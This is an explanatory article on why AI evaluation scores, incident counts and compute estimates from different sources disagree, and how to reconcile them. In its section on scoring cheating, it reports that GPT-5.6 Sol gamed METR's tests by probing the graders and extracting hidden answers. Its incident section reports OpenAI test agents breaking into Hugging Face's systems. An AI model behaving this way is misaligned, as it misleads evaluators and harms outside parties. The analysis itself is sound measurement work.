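# Combining AI safety figures from sources that do not agree

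## What does it mean that two sources cannot be reconciled?

Public debate about AI safety draws on three kinds of figures. Evaluation results record how a model performs or behaves in a test, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes. The companies that build the models publish many of these results, and government testing institutes and independent research groups publish others. Incident counts record how often AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers and volunteers compile them in public databases, largely from press reports. Compute estimates approximate how many chips a company has for training and running its models. Companies seldom publish full records of their chips, so outside groups such as Epoch AI, a research organisation, infer the totals from chip sales, electricity supply and spending. Legislators, regulators, journalists and forecasters use all of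 these figures, mostly without having helped produce any of them.

Sources often give different figures for what looks like the same thing. Reconciling two figures means explaining or adjusting the difference until they agree. Two sources cannot be reconciled when someone has tried this as far as the records allow and the remaining gap is too large to be explained by chance. Many pairs of figures that seem to contradict each other don't meet this condition, because nobody has yet checked whether they measure the same thing.

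### Target quantities and errors

The target quantity is exactly what a producer means to measure, including its unit, coverage and date. Metrologists, who study measurement, call it the measurand. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the reference dictionary of a joint committee of measurement bodies, gives the example of a steel rod. If the target is the rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, even a flawless reading needs a correction. A test score depends on many more conditions than a rod's length does. "The model solves 60% of the tasks" does not specify the version of the model, the number of attempts at each task, or the harness (the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits).

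No definition lists every condition. JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty "definitional uncertainty", and in practice no measurement of that target can be more certain than this allows. For example, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the chips that do this work could be counted as OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute or left out. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI follows each developer's own accounting and estimates that this choice may change its figures by around 10–25%, a difference that even a perfect inventory of chips would not reduce.

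Error is the difference between a measured value and the value it should have. Random error varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. The standard error is the typical size of this random error, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably on repetition, so collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. A biased definition or method causes systematic error, which the producer of a figure can correct for if they know its size.

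Shared error is error that several sources have in common because they use the same inputs or methods. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 uses a factor from its OpenAI estimate. This factor accounts for the power that a data centre's IT equipment draws beyond what the servers use. If it is too low, both estimates are too high.

### Four causes of disagreement

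A gap between two figures can come from four places, often from several at once. The examples are invented.

- The target quantities differ. One lab reports that a model solves 41% of a set of hacking tasks, another reports 68%. The lower figure is the share that the model solves at the first attempt, the higher one the share that it solves at least once in ten attempts. Both labs are right.
- Coverage or date differs. Two databases list AI incidents for the same year, one with 310 entries and one with 240. The keepers of the smaller database left out everything that happened outside the United States.
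- Random error. Two labs each draw 100 tasks at random from the same large pool and give the same model one attempt at each. One lab counts 52 successes and the other 58. The standard error on each score is about 5 points, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable.
- Systematic error. An analyst assumes that every chip in a 130-megawatt data centre draws 1,000 watts, and arrives at 130,000 chips. A rival who knows that the chips draw 1,300 watts arrives at 100,000. If the first analyst applies the method to fifty more data centres with the same chips, the result is fifty more totals that are 30% too high.

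Whether a discrepancy is a difference in coverage or a systematic error depends on what the producer claims the figure covers. Suppose an incident database draws only on the English-language press, so its count is low. If its producers disclose this, the difference is one of coverage and readers can allow for it, but if they present the same count as a world total, it has a systematic error.

Survey statisticians rule out harmless causes of a difference, such as different dates or populations, before they look for errors. European Social Survey (2024), a cross-national survey of attitudes, requires any outside benchmark for its samples to be accurate, match its measurements closely, cover the same population and come from as near the same date as possible. If these conditions hold, the difference can come from sampling error, from people the survey had no chance of reaching, or from people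 who did not respond. Sampling error is random, but missing people usually produce a systematic error because those who are hard to reach tend to differ from those who answer. Two AI figures need the same checks before anyone treats the gap between them as a sign of bad work.

### Differences that nobody can remove

Two sources can still disagree after the known differences between them have been adjusted for. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has two counts of jobs, one mainly from surveys of businesses and one from a survey of households. ONS (2025) reports a business count of 36.909 million and a household count of 35.184 million for December 2024, a gap of 1.724 million (figures are rounded). Its statisticians adjusted for every cause they could measure, including temporary foreign workers and people who live in communal establishments. These adjustments explained about 43%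 of the gap, leaving 0.974 million jobs unexplained. Sampling variability in the difference is about plus or minus 300,000 to 400,000 at 95% confidence, which is too small to account for the remainder.

An official review in 2006 listed around 30 reasons why the counts can differ, and about 20 of them still have no adjustment. One reason is that the household figure averages three months, while businesses report their jobs on a particular day. So the statisticians can name the likely causes but cannot say how many jobs each accounts for. They also run both surveys and hold the raw responses, advantages that someone comparing two AI labs' published scores usually lacks.

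Some discrepancies between figures about AI persist because the records that could explain them are confidential. Anthropic bought about 42% as much computing as OpenAI in 2025, measured by reported cloud spending. Measured by electrical power, it had about 75% as much at the end of the year, according to a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch AI describes the two ratios as in tension and offers several plausible explanations, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips, less efficient chips and differences in accounting. Anthropic's contracts and invoices would probably explain the difference, but they are not public.

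Evaluation results can be hard to reconcile because the test cannot always be repeated. A lab may test a model before release, and the developer may then alter or withdraw that version. Test questions can also leak into the training data of later models, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

Differences in definition are hard to reconcile when the definition determined what data was collected. The UK household survey has no question about third jobs, so statisticians cannot count them from the responses and have to estimate them separately. An incident database that recorded only cases with a named victim has the same limitation. A researcher who also wants near misses would have to go back to the original press reports, if they still exist.

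Finally, sources often cannot be checked against a true value. JCGM describes true values as unknowable in practice, even for lengths and weights, but a metrologist can at least compare a ruler with a more accurate one. The European Social Survey has no benchmark for its main questions, since it is run to collect data that do not otherwise exist, and can check only characteristics such as age and education. Incident counts are even harder to check. Nobody has ever observed the full number of harmful AI incidents in a year, including unreported ones, so nobody can say which of two databases comes closer to it.

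### The consistency test

Once two figures share a target quantity, the consistency test compares the gap between them with the gap that their random errors would typically produce. It divides the difference by the square root of the summed squared standard errors:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two figures, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. Suppose one figure is 100 with a standard error of 5, and the other is 120 with a standard error of 8. The squared standard errors, 25 and 64, add up to 89, whose square root is about 9.4. Dividing the difference of 20 by 9.4 gives about 2.1.

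This pair narrowly fails the conventional threshold of 2 given in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression* (Kacker, Kessel and Sommer, 2010). If both producers had measured the same thing, with normally distributed errors, a gap at least this large would still occur about 3 times in 100. Kacker and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as largely a matter of agreement between the interested parties, who bear the economic consequences.

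The test also extends to larger sets, in which every pair has to pass. Ten figures make 45 pairs, and at a threshold of 2, about two of those pairs would fail by chance even if all ten producers had done everything right. One failing pair found by searching through a long table is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If they are correlated, 2·r·s₁·s₂ is subtracted from the sum under the root, where r is the correlation. With r at 0.5, the example becomes 89 − 40 = 49, the root is 7, and the ratio rises from 2.1 to about 2.9. An error that pushes both figures the same way cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so error can explain less of the gap between them, and the simple formula is too lenient. A negative correlation has the opposite effect, as also noted in *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, an entry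 in the terminology of IUPAC, the international chemistry union.

The same cancellation keeps the test from detecting errors that the sources share. If two analysts copy the same wrong wattage from the same data sheet, their figures will agree closely and both will be wrong. Even the two UK jobs counts are not fully independent, because ONS takes the self-employment part of the business count from the household survey.

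The meaning of a failed test also depends on what the standard errors include. Many producers report only sampling error, so a failed test shows only that something besides sampling contributes to the difference. For the UK jobs figures, the published sampling range implies a standard error of roughly 150,000 to 200,000 on the difference, and the remaining 0.974 million is about five or six times that. Producers of compute estimates tend to give a 90% interval, a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the interval is roughly symmetric and bell-shaped, dividing its full width by 3.3 gives a standard error. The test cannot be run on counts published without any error estimate, as incident counts often are.

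A pass can be uninformative if the figures are imprecise. With standard errors of 30 and 40, the same gap of 20 gives a ratio of only 0.4, so the figures pass. IUPAC gives two possible explanations for a failure: a measurement was off, perhaps because someone understated its uncertainty, or the quantity itself changed between measurements. The second is a real possibility for AI, where a company can update a model without changing its name.

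Some figures must be equal because an accounting identity links them, which is a stronger reason than measuring the same thing. Statisticians measure US output once as spending and once as income, and the Cleveland Fed's *The Discrepancy Between Expenditure- and Income-Side Estimates of US Output* explains that the two totals should match because one person's spending is another's income. Any gap between them proves that at least one contains an error, whatever the standard errors are. No such identity links two labs' scores for the same model, so a small gap between those scores does not prove that either is wrong.

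Accounting identities link different totals for AI chips, but they have more terms than people remember. For example, chips sold equal chips running plus chips awaiting installation and chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the capacity running worldwide at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed) if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If a sales total differs from a total of running chips, the difference may simply be chips that have not been installed yet.

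### The order of work

Anyone combining figures from different sources should therefore align the definitions, coverage and dates first, then test whether the figures are consistent, and only then decide whether to pool them, choose one or keep them apart.

Testing whether two figures disagree is useful only after they have been adjusted to cover the same things over the same period. The two UK counts differed by 1.724 million jobs, of which 0.75 million had known and measurable causes. A test on the raw gap would have mixed these with the unexplained part. Unadjusted figures can also match by accident, such as when one database uses a wider definition than the other but covers a shorter period. However, each adjustment needs its own evidence, because an analyst who keeps adding adjustments until the gap closes can reconcile any two figures.

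Pooling means combining several estimates of one quantity into a single estimate. The standard method is an average that weights each figure by one over its squared standard error. For 100 and 120 with the errors above, the result is 105.6 with a standard error of 4.2. That error is smaller than either figure's own, even though the two figures failed the consistency test. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, explain that the error of the average depends only on the stated errors and not on how far apart the figures lie. If the second figure were 200 instead of 120, the standard error would still be 4.2. Because the pooled result does not show the conflict, the consistency test has to come first. Spread beyond what the stated errors explain is called dark uncertainty, and it requires a wider range than this formula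 gives.

Choosing one source over another makes sense when it suits the question better, and doesn't have to mean that the other is wrong. ONS (2022) prefers the household survey for the number of people in work, and the business surveys for jobs by industry because they give a more reliable breakdown. A regulator could similarly use one lab's score for what a model can do with the best available tools, and another's for what an ordinary customer gets.

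The remaining option is to keep the figures apart, which can be right even when everyone understands why they differ. Official statisticians call related figures coherent if they fit together or if their differences have been documented. AIHW's *Coherence*, a quality statement from Australia's health statistics agency, cautions that coherent figures do not necessarily agree. For example, the four UK nations each measure fuel poverty separately, with their own sources and methods. Statisticians have analysed the differences and explained them to users, but according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What do we mean by comparable statistics and data?*, it is still not possible to produce a UK-wide figure.

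## Why do evaluators report different results for the same AI model?

Two evaluators who publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark (a set of tasks with a rule for marking them) have often run different tests. Each chose a version of the model, a version of the tasks, a harness (the program that puts the tasks to the model), a prompt, a budget and a way of counting successes, and the benchmark's name determines few of these choices. Epoch AI compared four harnesses for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four word the instructions differently, and their default temperature, which controls how random the answers are, ranges from 0 to 1.

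Prompt and temperature make little difference to scores on GPQA-Diamond. When Epoch AI varied them for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Setup choices matter far more when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

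### Which model the evaluators tested

Developers sometimes announce scores for a model before they have finished it. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following April, Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, got a result closer to 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* explains that OpenAI had used a prerelease version of o3 and that FrontierMath had changed in the meantime. Because both the model and the test were different, the gap was little evidence that either score was wrong.

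Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of an open model, but evaluators often rent access from a hosting company instead, and some hosts introduce systematic errors. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment. Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning setting from the intermediary that Epoch AI used, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort.

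Two scores for the same model can differ and both be right if one was measured with safeguards and the other without. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has a safety classifier that, when triggered, hands the task to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. R&D World (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line.

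The effect can be much larger on tests of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports results from an internal test of how often a model misbehaves while operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has a rate of 22.0%, which falls to 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions. Astra's rate falls from 2.4% to 1.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of 9.5% without any such safeguard. Comparing that with Sol's 4.3% would make Sol look safer, even though Sol's rate without Auto-review is more than twice Fable 5.1's.

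OpenAI compares its models with Anthropic's in a generic harness with the extra protections off, which is the fairer way to compare the models themselves. A company that wants to know what could go wrong in the product its staff will use needs the rate measured with those protections on.

### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

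With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
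| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Because the effect of the harness depends on the reasoning effort, no fixed correction for the harness can be applied to other scores. The 99.9% is also the highest of six results that average 98.3%. Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases a figure upwards, though in this case by less than 2 points. OpenAI's launch tables also give each model's highest score at any effort.

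OpenAI had already found the cause in an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

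OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use the settings of its own products. It has an obvious interest in this, but its argument is reasonable because people who use Sol, including those who misuse it, get the version that remembers. ARC Prize replies that using the same minimal interface for every company's models allows a like-for-like comparison, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Epoch AI cautions that developers may end up tuning tailored harnesses to the test.

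But an identical harness handicaps some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning may lower their scores more than a rival's. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both a Standard score, which measures how well a model plays with very little help, and a Provider Adapter score, which measures how well it plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

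Some of the launch coverage dropped the harness labels. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, describes how reports, including TNW's own, put Astra's 99.9% alongside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. OpenAI's launch table puts the same two numbers in one row. Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points when both use the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 points of the apparent gain come from the change of harness.

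### Attempts, budgets and machines

Evaluators also differ in how many attempts they allow. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, within four. The actual figure is much lower because the failures cluster on the same tasks. One type of score can't be converted into the other without the results for each task.

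Token budgets limit how much text a model may read and write during a task. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a changelog entry corrects "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one result. Anyone who followed the original wording to reproduce that result would have run a more restrictive test.

The computer that the agent works on can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down tasks as soon as they exceeded their recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes. Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, and the score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

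The reason the score rises changes as the agent gets more resources. Up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer tasks crash but the score hardly moves, because most of the crashed attempts were going to fail anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fall by another 1.6 points while the score climbs by almost 4, because the agent can now install large software packages or run heavy computations that the limits used to prevent. Extra memory therefore first removes an error and then makes the test easier, which changes what the test measures. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

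Repeated runs of the same evaluation can produce different scores even with identical settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) draws on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that should make answers least random.

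### How to score a model that cheats

The largest disagreement in this section comes from one organisation and a single set of runs. METR, an independent research group, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

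METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

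An invented example shows why the treatment of such attempts matters. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards the three attempts and divides four by seven. METR made the same three calculations for Sol:

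| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

Evaluators who count cheating as failure measure the length of the longest tasks the model can complete within the rules at least half the time. A customer would want to know this, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. If evaluators count cheating as success, they measure the model's ability to pass by any means. That result lies far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, because even the longest tasks were then too easy to show where the model's success rate drops to half.

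Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. A model may well cheat most on tasks it cannot solve honestly, which would make the 71-hour estimate too high. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

The consistency test does not help here because the three figures come from the same attempts, so their overlapping intervals do not show that they agree. The lowest and highest figures are more useful as rough bounds. If Sol had been unable to cheat, each disputed attempt would have ended in an honest success or an honest failure, so its horizon would lie between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours.

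METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so another evaluator with stricter instructions might have recorded fewer disputed attempts. The cheating is itself an important finding for a safety assessment, whatever the time horizon.

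### Developer and outside scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench (2026) has 66 tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the major developers, runs each task three times and reports the average share solved per attempt. It says it uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that suits any model, in a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code. Artificial Analysis (2026) also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI published its own table when it launched Astra.

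| Model | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis, mini-SWE-agent | Artificial Analysis, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | – |

OpenAI's scores for its own models, Astra and Sol, are lower than the outside scores in mini-SWE-agent, and its scores for the two Claude models are higher, so the differences do not favor OpenAI. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and by 7.1 in Artificial Analysis's.

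Chance could explain all four gaps between the developer's scores and those from mini-SWE-agent. Both evaluators used the same 66 tasks, so the choice of tasks does not contribute to the gaps. Three attempts at each task make 198 attempts, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of at most 3.6 points. The error is smaller in practice, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If OpenAI made as many attempts, the standard error of the difference is at most about 5 points. With an error of 5 points, the largest gap, 3.8 points for Fable 5.1, has a ratio of 0.8 on the consistency test. Even if the real errors were half as large, the ratio would be about 1.5, below the threshold of 2.

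Both OpenAI models come out lower and both Claude models come out higher. This may have a systematic cause, such as the harness, but four models are too few to tell. Both of OpenAI's figures for its own models are within 2 points of the scores outside evaluators got in Codex.

Reported scores on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ enough to change the order of the models. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows OpenAI's figures, with GPT-5.5 at 88.0% and Claude Mythos 5 at 84.3%. R&D World's other table shows Anthropic's figure of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and an earlier OpenAI result of 83.4% for GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 is therefore either 3.7 points behind or 4.6 points ahead. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, run by the benchmark's maintainers, lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the maintainers' own harness, so the model's reported scores span almost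 10 points.

### Corrections that break a series

A benchmark's problems can also change after its release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch AI released a second version a month later, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to its changelog, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers. In Tier 4, the research-level set, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

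Epoch AI had previously fixed small errors without starting a new series. When it found a mistake in the wording of one Tier 4 problem, it reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10% on the tier and adjusted their scores, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. This kind of fix takes little work for one problem, but the June revision affected 19 of 50.

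The old scores cannot be converted into new ones without rerunning the model. A hypothetical model that solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, all of them among the 31 that needed no change, has an old score of 40%. On the new version it has at least 20 of 43, or 47%, because 7 problems that it failed were removed. If it also solves all 12 corrected problems, it has 32 of 43, or 74%.

Epoch AI therefore kept the first version as a separate series and tested a selection of older models on the second. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that scores rose for all of them while the rankings stayed broadly similar. A chart that joins old scores for older models to new scores for recent ones would exaggerate progress. Astra's 97.6% on the new Tier 4 has no equivalent on the old one, where even a perfect mathematician would have scored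 only 62% if correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong.

Terminal-Bench shows the same pattern. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, identified defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including instructions that did not match the tests and outside software that had changed since release. After the defects were repaired, scores across 19 combinations of model and harness rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The defects hurt most models similarly, so much of the error cancels when comparing models on the same version.

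According to Terminal-Bench, its version number now shows what evaluators must redo after a change. If the first digit changes, they must rerun the test because the tasks, tools or resources are different. If the second changes, they can regrade the old attempts. If only the third changes, the scores remain valid. The move from 3.0 to 4.0 removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Artificial Analysis went straight from version 2.1 to 4.0 and changed its harness from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent at the same time, so its Terminal-Bench series has two breaks at one date.

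By late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was leading Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, and the company had added version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the answers. Scores on the two versions are comparable only after someone regrades the older attempts.

### What a rerun can settle

If two evaluators want to measure the same thing, rerunning the test under common settings can remove most of the gap between their results, apart from random error. For example, Vals AI ran all the leading models in its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* comparison in the same harness, Terminus 2, so differences in harness cannot explain the gaps between their scores. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77%.

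Using the same settings matters more for some models than for others. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that Astra scored 87.4% in the Codex harness and almost exactly the same in Terminus 2, while GPT-5.5 scored about 5 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex. An evaluator who has measured a harness's effect on one model can't assume it will have the same effect on another.

Reruns can also show which setting caused a gap if the evaluator changes one setting at a time, but the order of the changes can affect the answer. In ARC Prize's figures, Astra scores 35.2% with no reasoning effort and the Standard harness, and 98.6% with maximum effort and the Provider Adapter. Changing the harness first adds 61.5 points, and raising the effort then adds only 1.9. Raising the effort first adds 27.5 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. Neither split is more correct, so an analyst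 should publish all four scores instead of dividing the gap between the two causes.

Rerunning a test can't settle whether a score should include safeguards, what a model may remember between moves or whether cheating counts as success. Repeating METR's test a thousand times would narrow the intervals around its three values for Sol but would not bring the values together. METR could reduce the disagreement by closing the loopholes that Sol exploited, because fewer attempts would then be disputed and the scoring rule would matter less. Until then, anyone who quotes one of these figures should state which rule produced it.

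Many outsiders cannot run the test that would settle a disagreement. An evaluator with only the public version of a model can test how the product behaves, but cannot check a score that the developer obtained with the safeguards off. OpenAI did give METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a version that METR calls "railfree", but under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

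## Can incident counts from different databases be combined?

Adding the totals from different databases gives a meaningless number, because the same event may appear in several of them, and each database has its own definition of an incident and its own rules for dividing events into entries. The main databases do publish the entries behind their totals, which makes incident counts easier for outsiders to check than private test results. By matching these entries one by one, outsiders can build a combined list for a narrow category and period, but it will mostly contain harms that reached the news.

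### How the databases find and define incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Members of the public submit news stories and other published reports, and human editors decide which to accept. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. Risks that have not yet led to such an event go on a separate list of "issues".

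The editors group all reports of one event under a single numbered entry, dated by the event. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed a March 2025 copy of the database, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automated process:

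1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events.
2. Language models sort the events that concern AI into incidents, which have led to actual harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event that started as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
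4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The software behind the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Entries can also carry the date of the news instead of the date of the harm. The monitor lists an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website under 10 November 2026. The breach happened in June, but the entry was based on news of the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator.

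Richards and colleagues describe both the AIAAIC repository and the AIID as collections of public reports, mainly from news and trade media, that outsiders submit and editors review. AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", so the repository's scope is not limited to AI or to incidents.

No filter makes the OECD's entries match the AIID's definition. If a self-driving car runs a red light without hitting anyone, the AIID's editors record a near harm, which they count as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is probably a hazard, because nobody was harmed. An analyst could include the OECD's hazards to capture such cases, but this would also add forecasts and policy disputes. Of the ten entries dated 10 November 2026 at the top of the OECD's monitor, four are hazards, including a prediction that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years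 and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

### The published counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives yearly figures for the AIID and monthly figures for the OECD's monitor. The monitor's front page shows a running total.

| Database | What it includes | Period | Count | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents and near harms | 2024 | 233 | 2025, according to the chart |
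| AIID | Incidents and near harms | 2025 | 362 | 2025, according to the chart |
| OECD | Incidents only | January 2026 | 435 | 2 February 2026 |
| OECD | Incidents only | Monthly average over six months | 326 | 2 February 2026 |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards | All years | about 18,935 | 10 November 2026 (newest entry) |

The OECD's average of 326 incidents a month comes to about 1,950 in half a year, more than five times the AIID's count for all of 2025. Stanford HAI explains that the OECD's process is automated and covers many languages, while the AIID's editors work more slowly and rely more on English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's figure leaves out near harms and the AIID's includes them, so the definitions do not explain the gap.

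The OECD's methodology page gives "around 10" incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The higher figure fits recent data better. A later copy of the OECD front page shows about 19,011 entries, 76 more than the earlier copy, and its newest entry is two days more recent, which suggests about 38 entries a day. The figure of 10 may be out of date, or it may refer to incidents alone, since 326 incidents a month is about 11 a day.

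### What one incident contains

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the attack as Incident 1604, dated 11 July. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The result of counting it depends on the unit:

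| Unit | What it means | Count for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One published article or document | As many as journalists and investigators wrote |
| Incident | One event with harm or near harm | 1 |
| Variant | A repeat of a known incident with the same system, the same cause and similar harm | 0, unless it happens again |
| Hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to harm | 0, because the harm occurred |
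| Affected party | A person or organisation that suffered harm | 1 company, or more if its users count |
| Participating agent | One running copy of the AI system | About 700 |

A regulator who wants to know how often companies lose control of a test needs the number of incidents, while a researcher studying how readily agents join an attack needs the figure of 700 out of 1,200. The number of reports mostly measures public attention.

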